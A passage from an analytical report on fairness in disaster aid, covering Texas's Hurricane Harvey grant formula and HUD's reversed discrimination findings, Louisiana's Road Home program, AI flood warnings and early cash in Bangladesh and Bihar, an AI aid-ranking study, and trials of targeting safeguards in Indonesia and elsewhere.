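| Cost per person who benefits | 15 |
| Share of the applicant's population that benefits | 10 |
| County's disaster risk | 10 |
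| Social vulnerability | 10 |
| Market value per person | 10 |
| Local planning, outside funding and resilience measures (5 each) | 15 |

Applications could earn at most 10 points for disaster risk, although the grant was meant to reduce that risk. According to HUD's *Supplemental Letter of Findings of Noncompliance* (2025), experts hired by the land office warned in January 2020 that the index used to measure this risk ignored coastal flooding. State emergency planners expected the area around Houston, Galveston and Beaumont to suffer 93% of Texas's hurricane losses. The land office later testified that the warning came too late to change the index.

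Houston, Harris County and the county's flood control district submitted 14 applications for about $1.34 billion, and none succeeded. Four smaller jurisdictions in the county won a total of $90 million, so the county's residents, who made up 51% of the eligible population, got 9% of the money.

### Two rules that moved the money

The rule on population share was simple:

points = 10 × people who benefit / population of the applicant

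| Applicant | People who benefit | Population | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Iola | 379 | 379 | 10 |
| City of Pasadena | 49,315 | 154,193 | 3.2 |
| Harris County Flood Control District | Nearly 800,000 | About 4.7 million | 1.7 |
| City of Houston, for Kashmere Gardens | 8,845 | 2.3 million | 0.04 |

(HUD gives Houston's score as 0.37, which looks like the percentage of residents who would benefit rather than the points. Either way, Houston got almost nothing.)

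A big city could do little to raise its score. The contest capped each project at $100 million, and winning projects cost about $1,600 per person on average. At that rate, a $100 million project would serve about 62,000 people and earn a city of a million 0.6 of the 10 points. The land office told investigators that rural communities had worried about "having to compete against the big boys", and that it had designed these 10 points to help them.

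The rule didn't mention race, but 45% of eligible Black and Hispanic residents lived in jurisdictions with more than a million people, compared with 25% of non-Hispanic white residents. Any rule that penalized jurisdictions for having large populations would therefore tend to disadvantage Black and Hispanic residents more.

The land office also split the round into two contests of about $500 million each. One was for the areas that HUD had listed as hardest hit, with 8.1 million people. The other was for 29 more counties, mostly inland, that the land office had added, with 1.1 million people. That made about $62 available per resident in the hardest-hit areas and $458 in the added counties. About 7% of eligible Black residents and 16% of eligible white residents lived in the added counties, so the average amounts available were:

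- Black residents: 0.93 × $62 + 0.07 × $458 = about $90
- White residents: 0.84 × $62 + 0.16 × $458 = about $125

The same calculation gives about $105 for Hispanic residents.

The split also made it harder for the hardest-hit areas to win funding. Only 30 of their 158 applications succeeded, compared with 50 of 66 in the added counties. Their lowest winning score was 78, compared with 65.27 in the added counties. This gap of almost 13 points is larger than the population rule alone could have caused, so the split probably hurt many applicants more than that rule did.

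HUD estimated that without either rule, more than $300 million would have gone to different projects and nearly a million more people would have benefited, about 600,000 of them from minority groups. But minority residents would have received only $40 million to $80 million more, or 4% to 8% of the round. One project may account for much of the increase in beneficiaries, because the flood control district's application covered nearly 800,000 people and HUD thought the district would have won an award in a single contest.

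Residents had a chance to object to the plan beforehand. The land office held eight hearings and received 4,144 written comments from 944 people. It then made three changes, none of which addressed the complaints about race. It is unclear whether people could have known about the split. HUD wrote in 2025 that the draft plan had not disclosed it, but wrote in 2026 that the proposed budget had shown it.

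### HUD's findings and their reversal

The complaint came from Texas Housers, a housing advocacy group, and the Northeast Action Collective, a group of residents of mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. In March 2022 HUD found that both rules had discriminatory effects and violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Texas refused to negotiate a settlement. In April 2023 HUD referred the case to the Justice Department, which sent it back two days later for more investigation.

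On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of president, HUD went further and found that the land office had discriminated intentionally. Its evidence was that the office knew minority communities on the coast faced greater risks, and had rejected several formulas that would have given the region around Houston between nearly $60 million and $200 million out of $500 million. HUD referred the case to the Justice Department again, but withdrew the referral a month later under the new administration.

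HUD's *Letter of Determination and Finding of Compliance*, issued in late January 2026, rescinded both findings and closed the case. The letter bears the name of the same regional director as the 2022 finding. HUD reversed itself partly on legal grounds, now holding that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, not harmful effects alone. It also rejected the earlier findings under the Fair Housing Act, which does allow claims based on effects.

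The factual dispute is mainly about what to measure. In 2022 HUD looked at how much money each group could compete for and how high a score its communities needed. In 2026 it looked at who benefited from the winning projects, including those from two smaller contests for earlier floods. These projects served about 1.5 million people, and the state counted roughly 1.2 million of them as Hispanic or nonwhite. The state's lawyer, Liu (2025), in *Referral of Texas General Land Office for Enforcement*, gave that share as about two-thirds, although 1.2 million is 80% of 1.5 million. Either figure is higher than the minority share of the eligible population, about 56%.

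Both measurements could be right. The complainants' own analysis found that Black residents were underrepresented among the beneficiaries of the first Harvey round but did not find this for Hispanic residents, so a total for all minorities can look fair even when one group does badly. Counting beneficiaries also treats someone protected by a $1,000 share of a project the same as someone protected by a $10,000 share.

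The state had a stronger defense for rejecting Houston's Kashmere Gardens project. Fifteen points depended on cost per person, which should have favored dense cities, and land office staff had expected Houston and Harris County to win most of the money. But Houston asked for $94 million to protect fewer than 9,000 people, or more than $10,000 per person. According to HUD's 2026 letter, the project would have lost even with all 10 points for population share. Pasadena, a mostly Hispanic city in the same county, won with a project that cost $959 per person.

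That explains one failure, but not why other applications from the hardest-hit areas lost despite outscoring winners elsewhere. And Iola got full marks for population share with a project costing about $11 million, or $29,000 for each of its 379 residents.

Texas Housers (2026) promised to keep seeking justice after HUD closed the case, but did not announce a lawsuit. The complainants may still be able to sue, because the Fair Housing Act's two-year limit excludes the time HUD spent investigating.

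### The faster political remedy

Houston's politicians got results much sooner. Six days after announcing the winners, Land Commissioner George P. Bush said he would seek $750 million directly for Harris County. The land office then canceled the second round. Bush, a Republican, had angered both his own party and Democrats. The Texas Tribune's *New Texas plan for federal Hurricane Harvey aid yields same old result* (2022) explains that Republican county commissioners had persuaded voters to approve a $2.5 billion flood bond by promising to use it to attract federal money, including money that Bush controlled.

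With the $90 million from the contest, the county's total came to $840 million, or about $180 per resident. The correction was large, but the total per resident was still less than half of the $458 set aside for the added counties. None of the money was directly for the city of Houston. Coastal places with less political influence gained less. The Texas Tribune calculated that a later plan to distribute $1.2 billion through regional councils would leave two inland regions with $752 per resident, counting their earlier awards. A coastal region that includes Jefferson County, where Harvey's rainfall was heaviest, would get $441. HUD approved this plan two weeks after its own fair housing office had found discrimination in the contest.

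Each authority blamed another, as in England and at Stanford. A HUD spokesman said Texas was responsible for the formula, according to The Texas Tribune's *Houston, Harris County get nothing in latest round of $1 billion federal* (2021). Bush falsely blamed the Biden administration and suggested that Harris County's applications were sloppy.

Bush was then running for state attorney general, and opponents criticized his handling of the money. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that he came third in Harris County in the March primary. He lost the runoff to Ken Paxton, the incumbent. The Harris County result is consistent with voters punishing him for the formula, but estimating how many votes he lost because of it would require comparing the result with earlier elections or similar counties.

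Much of the money was slow to produce flood protection. In June 2026, the new land commissioner, Dawn Buckingham, warned that Harris County could lose nearly $1 billion in federal mitigation funding (Groogan, 2026, *Texas GLO chief warns Harris County likely to lose massive flood control*). In September, HUD granted a final one-year extension (Hawkins, 2026, *Harris County granted one-year extension to continue Hurricane Harvey projects*). These delays lend some support to the state's argument that sending money to the riskiest places isn't enough if they can't spend it. But the county could not have started early on the direct grant, because HUD approved it only in March 2022.

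### Louisiana's Road Home grants

When HUD closed the Texas case, it relied partly on a 2011 appeals court ruling about Road Home, Louisiana's program for homeowners after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Road Home paid the cost of repairs or the house's value before the storm, whichever was lower, up to $150,000, minus insurance and other aid.

Suppose two identical houses each need $130,000 of repairs, but one was worth $200,000 before the storm and the other, in a poorer neighborhood, was worth $80,000. If grants are capped at a house's pre-storm value, the first owner gets $130,000 and the second gets $80,000, although their repairs cost the same. Houses in Black neighborhoods of New Orleans tended to be worth less than similar houses in white ones, so a formula that ignored race still tended to give owners in Black neighborhoods less for the same repairs.

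In 2022, ProPublica, The Times-Picayune and WWL-TV published an analysis of Road Home's effects by neighborhood. After grants, insurance and federal aid, people in the poorest parts of New Orleans still had to cover about 30% of their rebuilding costs themselves, compared with 20% in the richest parts. The 10-point difference is smaller than the example might suggest, probably because many owners received extra grants and some houses were worth at least as much as their repairs would cost.

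Fair housing groups and Black homeowners sued HUD and the state of Louisiana in 2008. During the case, Louisiana lifted a cap on extra grants for owners with low or moderate incomes, which gave more than 13,000 of them about $473 million in total. The appeals court sided with the government at a preliminary stage, reasoning that letting people challenge a single element of a formula would "expose almost any grant formula to litigation". A few months later the two sides settled for $62 million in further grants to owners who had not managed to rebuild.

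The court's concern was reasonable, since almost any formula has some element that disadvantages some group. But the outcome shows that a lawsuit can lead to payments without a final ruling that the formula was illegal. Those payments came years after Katrina, too late for owners who had already sold or moved away.

### Which kinds of aid reach poorer places

Texas's contest was unusual in favoring small places. *Assessing social equity of federal disaster aid distribution*, by Miao, Davlasheridze and Reilly, examined six federal programs across about 3,000 counties over roughly two decades and found that populous counties received disproportionately more aid in all six. The state's worry that rural areas would lose out to cities therefore had some basis, even if its remedy was excessive.

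Miao and colleagues predicted storm damage from rainfall and wind speed, then estimated how aid varied with damage and with a county's other characteristics. Using weather data matters because reported damage partly reflects wealth. A flood that ruins an expensive house causes a larger dollar loss than one that ruins a cheap house, even if the poorer family is worse off afterward.

Programs that pay local governments to rebuild or reduce risk gave more to better-off counties, while programs for individuals gave more to counties with lower incomes and more vulnerable residents. Miao and colleagues link the difference to program design. Grants to governments generally require state and local authorities to pay up to a quarter of the cost, and the applications can be complex. A poor county may lack the matching funds or staff with time to apply. But the six programs had different combinations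 of features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one requirement.

*Damages Done* (2019), by the sociologists Junia Howell and James Elliott, tracked the wealth of about 3,500 families from 1999 to 2013. Its model estimates that in a county with $10 billion of disaster damage, white residents gained about $126,000 in wealth over the period, while Black residents lost about $27,000 and Hispanic residents about $29,000. The study also compared counties that received at least $900 million from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with counties that received almost nothing. In the heavily aided counties, white residents accumulated about $55,000 more than similar white residents elsewhere, while Black residents accumulated about $82,000 less than similar Black residents elsewhere.

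The gap is better evidence that disasters and unequal wealth go together than that relief causes the inequality, so it doesn't establish that FEMA's aid cost Black families $82,000. Aid follows damage, so the counties that received the most aid had also suffered the worst disasters. The figures cover aid to whole counties and don't show which families received it. The period also included the housing crash, which hit Black and Hispanic families' wealth especially hard, and large coastal counties may have had different housing markets from the rest of the country.

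AI could affect these patterns even if it never chooses who gets aid. By 2024 FEMA was using machine learning to find damaged buildings in aerial images, with analysts checking the results. It was also testing generative AI to help local governments write mitigation plans. Faster damage estimates could speed up relief, but aid would still favor expensive property if it depended on the value of what was lost. Help with paperwork could reduce one of the barriers Miao and colleagues describe, though a county would still need to raise its share of the cost.

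### Trust, votes and the absence of unrest

Most of the evidence on reactions in Texas comes from politicians and campaigners. It shows that they thought the contest was unfair, but not whether ordinary residents stopped trusting the land office or accepting its right to decide. Katrina offers better survey evidence on race. In September 2005, the Pew Research Center found that 66% of Black Americans thought the government would have responded faster if most of the victims had been white, compared with 17% of white Americans. This was a national survey about the emergency response, taken before Road Home existed, so it can't show how unequal grants affected trust. But it suggests that many Black homeowners would have doubted the government before they saw the formula.

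People in Houston could also respond by voting. *The Politics of Disaster Relief* (Oliver and Reeves, 2015) reviews dozens of studies and concludes that voters reward relief spending and tend to punish slow or ineffective responses, however well prepared the government was. That gives politicians a weak incentive to spend on drains, whose benefits may not appear for years, and a stronger one to announce the spending. Bush's office issued 39 news releases on the day of the results, each tailored to a county with a winning project.

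Elections, lawsuits and complaints may have prevented unrest by absorbing people's anger, but the nature of the aid explains the lack of unrest at least as well. A family in Houston lost a possible flood project and may never have heard of the application. It didn't get a rejection letter or watch a richer neighbor collect cash, as villagers in Indonesia did. Only mayors and county officials certainly knew they had lost, and they had lawyers, press contacts and influence in their parties.

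The civil rights complaint may even have damaged trust. It let residents seek a review of the decision, but the same department called the formula discriminatory under one president and lawful under the next. Supporters of the state could see the first finding as political, as Buckingham did, and supporters of the complainants could see the second the same way.

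## Bangladesh: who is reached by AI flood warnings and aid rankings

Texas had a fixed sum for flood projects, so any formula would have left some places without a project. Sending a flood warning to one more village costs almost nothing, yet many people in Bangladesh and nearby India still don't get one. Whether a family hears a forecast can depend on who owns a smartphone, and whether it gets early cash can depend on its mobile money provider. Several evaluations have measured these gaps, but not their effect on trust in government.

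### From a river forecast to a family

In a flood warning system, a model predicts the river's level, an agency decides whether the predicted flood is serious enough to act on, someone passes on the warning, and families decide what to do. In some programs, the forecast also triggers a cash payment.

AI has probably made the first step, forecasting floods, more equal. According to Rest of World's *In Bangladesh, Google AI helps deliver cash before floods*, the national forecasting center predicts river levels three days ahead, using weather forecasts, satellite images and a dense network of river gauges. Google's Flood Hub gives five days' warning. It learns patterns from past river and weather data, so it also works on rivers without gauges.

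River forecasts are less help with flash floods. Shampa, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *When Warnings Fall Short*, point out that these develop within hours, whereas payments triggered by forecasts need seven to nine days. Google does predict flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, but only in urban areas, according to Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*. Before the floods of August 2024, the official warning for southeastern Bangladesh came one day before the cloudbursts, as the timeline in CPD's *Recent Floods in Eastern Bangladesh* (2024) shows. (CPD is the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a private research organization.)

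The larger gaps are in delivering the warnings. On Jamira, a river island without electricity, few people own smartphones. Idris Mollah, a farmer there, told Rest of World that he sometimes crosses the river to watch the news on a friend's television. Floods also cut off people who have phones. ACAPS (2024) reported that about 22% of phone towers in the 11 flooded districts were out of service in August 2024, and that the floods affected 42.4% of towers in Feni district.

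Personal connections can matter as much as phones for receiving flood warnings. In the interviews for *Potential of Community Volunteers in Flood Early Warning Dissemination*, one Bangladeshi who worked in local disaster management reported getting hourly updates by email, fax and phone during the rainy season. Most of the other participants had received no official warning, and two had heard through relatives, local political leaders or people they met in their free time. There were too few interviews to estimate what share of the country receives official warnings.

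### Adding volunteers in Bihar

The best evidence on how flood warnings reach people comes from Bihar, an Indian state upstream of Bangladesh on the Ganges. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* describes a trial economist Maulik Jagnani and colleagues are running with Google in 319 panchayats, local councils that each cover two to five villages. An earlier survey in flood-affected parts of the state found that only about one in five people used a smartphone.

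In every panchayat, Google sent flood alerts to Android phones that had location services switched on. In a randomly chosen half, trained volunteers also spread the alerts by loudspeaker, by phone and from door to door. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives early results:

| Effect of adding volunteers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 (up 294%) | 3.52 (up 503%) |
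| Received any alert | 26% more likely | 71% more likely |
| Received an alert before the water came | 45% more likely | 83% more likely |
| Trusted the alerts completely | 56% more likely | 91% more likely |

The first row implies that households with phone alerts alone received about 0.8 alerts in the 2022 flood season and 0.7 in 2023, although Google's forecast covered them throughout. The other rows are harder to interpret because they give relative increases without a starting point. A 71% increase could mean a rise from 20% of households to 34%, or from 50% to 86%.

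In inland areas, households with volunteers were also 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood, according to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*. IDinsight reports that households in volunteer areas spent about 8,600 rupees (roughly $100) less on treating illness and injury. That is a very large saving for a warning to produce, and it may not hold up in the final results.

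Both groups had Google's alerts, so the trial measures only what the volunteers added to the AI forecast. The volunteers would have had less to pass on without the forecast, but the forecast alone reached few people.

### Early cash and the wrong phone account

A warning is of limited use to a family that can't afford to act on it. Mollah said that with money he would store food and strengthen his house before a flood, but with only a forecast he would talk to his neighbors and "do what I can".

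In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent poor households along the Jamuna River enough money for about two weeks of food, mostly before the flood peaked. Conventional river models triggered the payments. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that WFP took 40,000 households from the lists of earlier aid programs, reached 38,000 of them by phone and paid 23,434.

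Most of the other families missed out because they used a mobile money company other than bKash or because their bKash account had gone dormant. To save time, WFP had hired only bKash, one of 16 companies that offered such accounts.

This rule doesn't seem to have favored richer families. In a later census of part of the area, 87% of the poorest fifth of households had a mobile money account, compared with 84% of all households. Paid and unpaid families had similar housing and phone use, although slightly more unpaid respondents had no schooling (53%, compared with 51% of paid ones). The exclusion was closer to arbitrary, so an audit for bias against the poor might well miss it. But the exclusion would still fail the test of consistency, which people in earlier studies of procedural fairness cared about most.

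Among unpaid households, 60% said they had received an early warning and 53% took some action to prepare. WFP's phone campaign reached 38,000 households just before one of the worst floods in decades, but the callers did not tell anyone that a flood was coming. Nearly a third of unpaid households went at least a full day without food during the flood. In a smaller follow-up survey, paid households were 62% less likely than unpaid ones to recall going a day without food. WFP did not choose the unpaid group at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain some of that gap.

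*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial in Nepal and Bangladesh, supports the finding that timing matters. It compared villages that got cash within days of a flood's peak with villages that got the same sum a month or more later. In the weeks before the second group was paid, people in the first group were 4.2 percentage points more likely to be eating adequately and reported less depression. The groups had similar outcomes once both had been paid, so early cash brought an extra benefit with no later disadvantage. But WFP had picked all the recipients before the floods, and Christian and colleagues note that their experiment could not show whether acting early sends money to the wrong people.

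In March 2023, GiveDirectly used a Google forecast to pay $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages in Mozambique as a cyclone approached. Severe flooding missed those villages but hit others nearby, which the charity could not pay because it had not enrolled them. Nearly everyone it paid was poor, and 90% had lived through a significant flood in the previous year, so the money was hardly wasted. But people in the flooded villages could reasonably have asked why the cash went to others instead of them.

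GiveDirectly considered enrolling people along a storm's path by phone, but concluded that this would probably exclude the poorest half of affected families in Mozambique. Enrolling more villages in person would reach people without phones, but would cost more and leave less money for payments.

Bangladesh's government has now adopted payments that are triggered before a flood. Its 2026 program covers 100,229 households in three districts, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises*. The program's insurance pays at most $6 million, or about $60 per household, and a separate fund covers smaller floods. A local organization estimated that communities along the Jamuna need at least three times the support they get, so here too the budget may exclude more people than the forecast does.

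### Ranking 87 sub-districts

After a flood, officials also have to decide which places to help first. In 2024, the distribution of aid may not have closely matched the damage. *Noakhali saw most damage from flooding, Feni got the most aid* (2024) reports CPD's estimate that Noakhali district received 93 taka of aid per person and Feni 166. Total damage is only a rough guide to need, though, because Noakhali has many more people than Feni.

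In *Toward Equitable Recovery*, Yesmin and Akter (2025) propose an AI ranking to correct imbalances of this kind. They use data on 87 upazilas (sub-districts) in 11 districts that flooded in 2022. A neural network predicts each upazila's economic damage from traits such as poverty, housing quality and flood depth. The priority score used for the ranking weights predicted damage at 60% and a vulnerability score at 40%.

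Yesmin and Akter worried that a model could pick up old biases against particular districts, so they trained theirs to make predictions without information about the district. The network has three parts. The first turns the traits into a set of numbers, called an internal representation. The second uses those numbers to predict damage, and the third uses them to predict the district. Training makes the third part as accurate as possible, while adjusting the first part to minimize

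damage error − *λ* × error in predicting the district

The minus sign means the first part does better when its numbers make the district harder to identify. A larger *λ* puts more weight on hiding the district. If the third part does no better than guesswork, the numbers no longer reveal where the sub-district is.

The study's main fairness measure is a parity gap, the largest difference between any two districts in average predicted damage. R-squared is the share of the variation in damage that the model explains.

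| *λ* | Parity gap | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | $6.54 million | 0.811 |
| 0.5 | $4.87 million | 0.796 |
| 1 (chosen model) | $3.82 million | 0.784 |
| 2 | $3.54 million | 0.761 |

The chosen model cut the gap by 41.6%. The loss of fit looks small, although the average squared error rose by 14%.

A smaller gap is fair only if the districts needed similar amounts of help. Suppose flooding did $12 million of damage to the average sub-district in one district and $4 million in another. A perfect model's estimates would have a gap of $8 million. A model that cut the gap by 41.6%, to about $4.7 million, would have to underestimate the first district's damage, overestimate the second's, or both.

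Flood damage differed a great deal between districts. Sunamganj, where the flood covered 94% of the land, suffered $159.6 million of the official total of $405.5 million. Deep water suggests that a sub-district is in Sunamganj, so hiding which district it belongs to may also discard information about how badly it flooded. Parity between districts would make more sense if officials knew that damage reports understated the losses in some of them, but in that case correcting the reports would be better.

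Yesmin and Akter report that their model's average error for Sunamganj fell by 30% and that poor sub-districts in the northeastern wetlands moved up the ranking. If so, the model might help the right places despite its odd fairness measure. However, the average error outside the wetlands rose by 36%, which they describe as intentional.

Another weakness is that the model predicts damage in dollars rather than need or past aid, so it can't show that officials had neglected anyone. As with flood damage in the United States, the loss of a cheap house counts for less than damage to an expensive one, although the vulnerability score partly makes up for this. The inputs also include the numbers of damaged roads, wells and clinics, so officials would have to survey much of the damage before the model could predict it. This removes most of the advantage of a prediction that takes a hundredth of a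 second.

Yesmin and Akter trained the model on only 70 sub-districts and tested it on 17. If the test included every district, at least five districts were represented by just one sub-district, so a single unusual sub-district could change the parity gap.

Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. The average damage of $8.14 million across 87 sub-districts implies a total of about $708 million, far above the official $405.5 million. In the text, the chosen model has the same average error inside and outside the wetlands, but in a table the two errors differ by $0.67 million. The study's listed sources for damage and poverty statistics cover whole districts, and it doesn't explain how it got figures for sub-districts. If it estimated them from the district totals, the model's good fit may be weak evidence of its accuracy for real sub-districts.

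Nobody has reported using the ranking to distribute aid. *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026), which describes a software package that includes the method, repeats the results without a field trial. It also reports all of Sunamganj district's damage as if it had occurred in the sub-district that rose from 14th to 6th place. The study reasonably demonstrates that the technique can shrink a gap between predictions, but it is very weak evidence that the technique would make aid fairer.

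### What agencies report about their own tools

Humanitarian use of AI had become common by late 2026, but most published figures come from the agencies and companies themselves, and they are often figures for coverage. Matias and Brandt, who both work at Google, write that the company's river forecasts cover more than 2 billion people in around 150 countries, and that it works with official alert agencies in over 100 countries. The Bihar households that got less than one alert a season would count as covered.

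WFP's HungerMap Live combines data on weather, prices, conflict and nutrition to estimate where people are going hungry. A version released in April 2026 also predicts where hunger will get worse. In UN News' *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), WFP credits the tool with identifying urgent need in Burhakaba district, where the agency then gave food to 48,000 people. The account doesn't compare this with what staff would have found without AI, or say which districts got less as a result. WFP can reach only one in ten Somalis in need, so the choice of district matters. Simon Renk, who leads this work for WFP in Somalia, said that better evidence for setting priorities "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

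The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organization, says in *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* that it uses AI in 20 projects. One project uses satellite images to look for children whom censuses missed, so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan (2026), the IRC's own research chief, forecasts in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that it will find 10% to 20% more children. Pilots are due to start in Somalia.

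Annan's account of a failure is more persuasive. In a six-month test in four countries, staff scored answers from an AI assistant for people seeking information in a crisis. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%. Because almost one in four still failed, the organization kept a person checking every answer.

The field evaluations are not fully independent either. Google is a partner in the Bihar trial, *Fast Action for Floods* has ten authors, five of whom worked for WFP, and the UN's humanitarian office supported the study of the 2020 payments. But random assignment in the first two studies makes it harder for a sponsor to influence the result, and all three compared people who got help with people who didn't.

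### The missing evidence on trust and unrest

None of these evaluations reports an effect on trust in government or on unrest. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019) lists protective behavior, recovery, economic and health conditions, and the spread of alerts as its registered outcomes for Bihar. The survey question about trusting alerts comes closest, but it concerns the message rather than an institution's right to decide. Some of the increase in reported trust may have come from more people getting an alert they could judge.

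The idea that unequal warnings damage legitimacy is therefore inferred from other kinds of aid. It is weakest at the second step of the sequence, because people who never get a warning may not know that others did. Even people who are angry about a flood may blame someone else. In August 2024, students at several Bangladeshi universities protested against India, which they accused of opening a dam upstream. India's government said that heavy rain had made the dam overflow. Yale University's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* describes a Bihar village where no warning came in 2022, and fights broke out over saving crops and livestock as the water rose.

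Early cash is more likely to cause resentment because neighbors can see who got it. GiveDirectly planned a 2026 trial in northern Bangladesh that could test this. The plan covers more than 100,000 families in four groups. One group gets $85 before a flood, another gets the same amount afterward, a third gets only a warning, and the fourth gets nothing from the program. Payments start when Google's model predicts that more than half of a village will flood.

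Before and after the flood season, researchers could ask people in all four groups whether they think the government and the charity have the right to choose who gets help, and whether they themselves would obey the next evacuation order. Researchers would also need to interview families the program missed in paid villages and ask whom they blame. They could also compare villages just above and just below the 50% line, as was done near the cut-off in Uruguay. They could separate the effect of unfairness from that of simply lacking help by sending alerts only to smartphones in some villages and also through volunteers in others, while official warnings continue everywhere.

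Such a study could measure trust and compliance, but unrest would be hard to measure. If protests occurred in 2% of communities, a trial as large as Bihar's would include about six such communities, too few to tell whether unequal warnings had affected unrest.

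## Which fairness safeguards have been tested and what they achieved

The flood-warning studies measured who got help but not whether people trusted the institutions behind it, and research on fairness safeguards has a similar gap. The best evidence comes from two randomized trials in Indonesia. In one, households were told what aid they were owed, and in the other, they had to apply for it. Both changes got more help to the poor, but there is no sign that either made people more willing to accept the government's right to choose who receives aid, and telling households what they were owed increased protests. The evidence for most other safeguards comes from surveys, simulations or reasoning from past failures.

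### Telling people what they are owed

Indonesia's Raskin program ("rice for the poor") entitled 17.5 million poor households to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. Local officials sold much of the rice to ineligible households, charged 42% more than the official price, and lost some of the rice to theft. Eligible households received about a third of the intended subsidy, and only 30% of them knew they were eligible.

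*Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in 572 villages. In 378 of them, chosen at random, the government mailed eligible households a card confirming that they qualified and stating how much rice they could buy. Eligible households there received a 26% higher subsidy than those in the other villages, about $3.40 a month instead of $2.70, even though most never got their card. Ineligible households received no less in total, so the gain seems to have come from less theft. After 18 months eligible households were still about 14% better off.

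Adding the official price to the card roughly doubled the gain, although the statistical evidence for that difference is fairly weak. In half of the card villages, facilitators also posted the list of recipients in every hamlet and played an announcement over the mosque loudspeaker. The gain was 34% in those villages and 17% in villages that only got cards. Posting the list helped more cards reach their owners. It also let people know that their neighbors had seen the list, which matters because a village head can punish one person who complains more easily than a group.

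The cards also caused trouble. Village leaders reported protests in 11% of villages without cards and about 18% of villages with them. Complaints from people who got no rice became more common, while complaints from people who got some became rarer. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a bargaining model, in which a villager complains if

(chance of being eligible × value of the benefit) − cost of complaining > what the village head offers

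Suppose the benefit is worth $10 and complaining costs $3. A villager who sees a 50% chance of being eligible will accept any offer above $2. Once a card confirms eligibility, the same villager will refuse anything below $7. If the village head raises the offer from $3 to $6, the villager will still complain, even though the offer is better than before. Gurr's account of relative deprivation is similar, because the card raises what people believe they are entitled to.

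A ministry that judged the cards by the number of protests would have scrapped them. The government had reason to worry about protests, because more than 2,000 village officials had refused to help with the BLT cash program in 2008. In some villages, it therefore tried mailing cards only to the poorest tenth of households. These villages had fewer protests, and the households that got cards gained as much as cardholders elsewhere. But the other eligible households gained nothing, so protests fell partly because fewer people knew what they were owed.

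The trial shows that information can improve delivery of a subsidy. It did not make the government's list more accurate, and trust in the government was not one of its main outcomes. The extra subsidy families received was worth more than seven times what the cards cost, even if the effect lasted only 18 months. The costs would be different in an emergency, because an agency can't mail cards until it has a list, and the families may have left their homes.

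Posting names publicly also reveals who is poor. Rural Togolese told interviewers they feared the shame of others knowing they were short of money. Stigma was probably less of a problem in Indonesia, where about 87% of people placed themselves on the bottom three rungs of a six-rung ladder from poorest to richest. An agency should find out how much stigma posting names would cause before it does so.

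### Making people apply

The second trial compared two ways of using a proxy means test to choose recipients for Indonesia's Family Hope Program, whose payments were worth about $900 over six years (Olken 2019, *Designing Anti-Poverty Programs in Emerging Economies in the 21st Century*). In some villages, interviewers went door to door and the government automatically enrolled households that scored as poor enough. In the others, households had to apply at a set time and place before the government gave them the same test, with an additional home visit for borderline cases.

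About 61% of eligible households applied, compared with 10% of ineligible ones. Recipients in the application villages were 20% poorer on average than those in the automatic villages. The formula itself was no better, but it had fewer chances to make a mistake. In a district of 1,000 households with 900 ineligible, a test that wrongly passes 2.5% of ineligible households will put about 22 of them on the list. If only 90 of the 900 apply, the same error rate gives about two. (The real saving would be smaller, because people who apply probably look poorer to the formula than those who don't.)

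Very poor households were more likely to receive benefits in villages where they had to apply, even though the other 39% of eligible households there didn't apply. Olken suggests that interviewers had missed some poor households in the villages where households didn't have to apply, especially those on the outskirts.

The trip to the office probably kept better-off people away. In Togo, where people could register by phone, the poorest phone users were only somewhat more likely than others to try. Applying in person can cost a day's wages, and a flood or a lockdown would make it impossible for many of the people who most need help. A permanent application desk might do better because families could apply right after losing their income, but the trial used fixed dates and so did not test this. Olken reports effects on accuracy, not on satisfaction or unrest.

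### Drawing lots

When an agency can't tell which of several equally poor families needs help most, it could choose among them by public lottery. Bance and Schnitzer (2021), in *Can the Luck of the Draw Help Social Safety Nets?*, see "no immediate reason" not to do this for aid programs, particularly during emergencies in very poor and fragile places, though they call for more research.

Choosing recipients by random draw instead of a selection scheme would often lose little accuracy in very poor places. *Targeting in Ultra-Poor Settings* (Schnitzer, Della Guardia and Lake, 2022) compared 18 selection schemes in six Sahel countries. The median proxy means test gave the poorest households 20% more than a random draw would have, and the median community-based scheme gave them 6% more. Most schemes were no better than chance at finding households short of food.

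The evidence on whether people think lotteries are fair is less clear. Schnitzer and colleagues report that 90% of people who lost a lottery in the Democratic Republic of the Congo thought the process was fair, compared with 38% under a community-based method in Senegal. But these were separate programs in different countries, so the gap could have many causes besides the method.

*Benefits by Luck* (Bueno, Nunes and Zucco, 2024) studied a Brazilian housing program that allocated heavily subsidized homes by lottery. In Rio de Janeiro, 712,885 people entered at least one draw, and 44,711 of them (about 6%) had been selected by August 2017. The city used the numbers from a trusted national lottery, so few people had grounds to suspect cheating. Support for the method was still low, though much higher among winners than losers. A separate experiment with a national sample found that people considered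 lotteries less fair than selection by need or by place in a queue. Lotteries also did little to reduce suspicion of political manipulation.

The political theorist Peter Stone, whom Bueno and colleagues cite, argues that a lottery is useful when there are no good reasons for choosing one claimant over another and there may be bad ones. The people interviewed in Brazil thought there were good reasons, because some applicants were needier than others and the draw ignored this. A lottery would probably meet less resistance in a village where nearly everyone is destitute, or if the agency used it only for families whose scores are too close for the model to separate, but the Brazilian study tested neither case.

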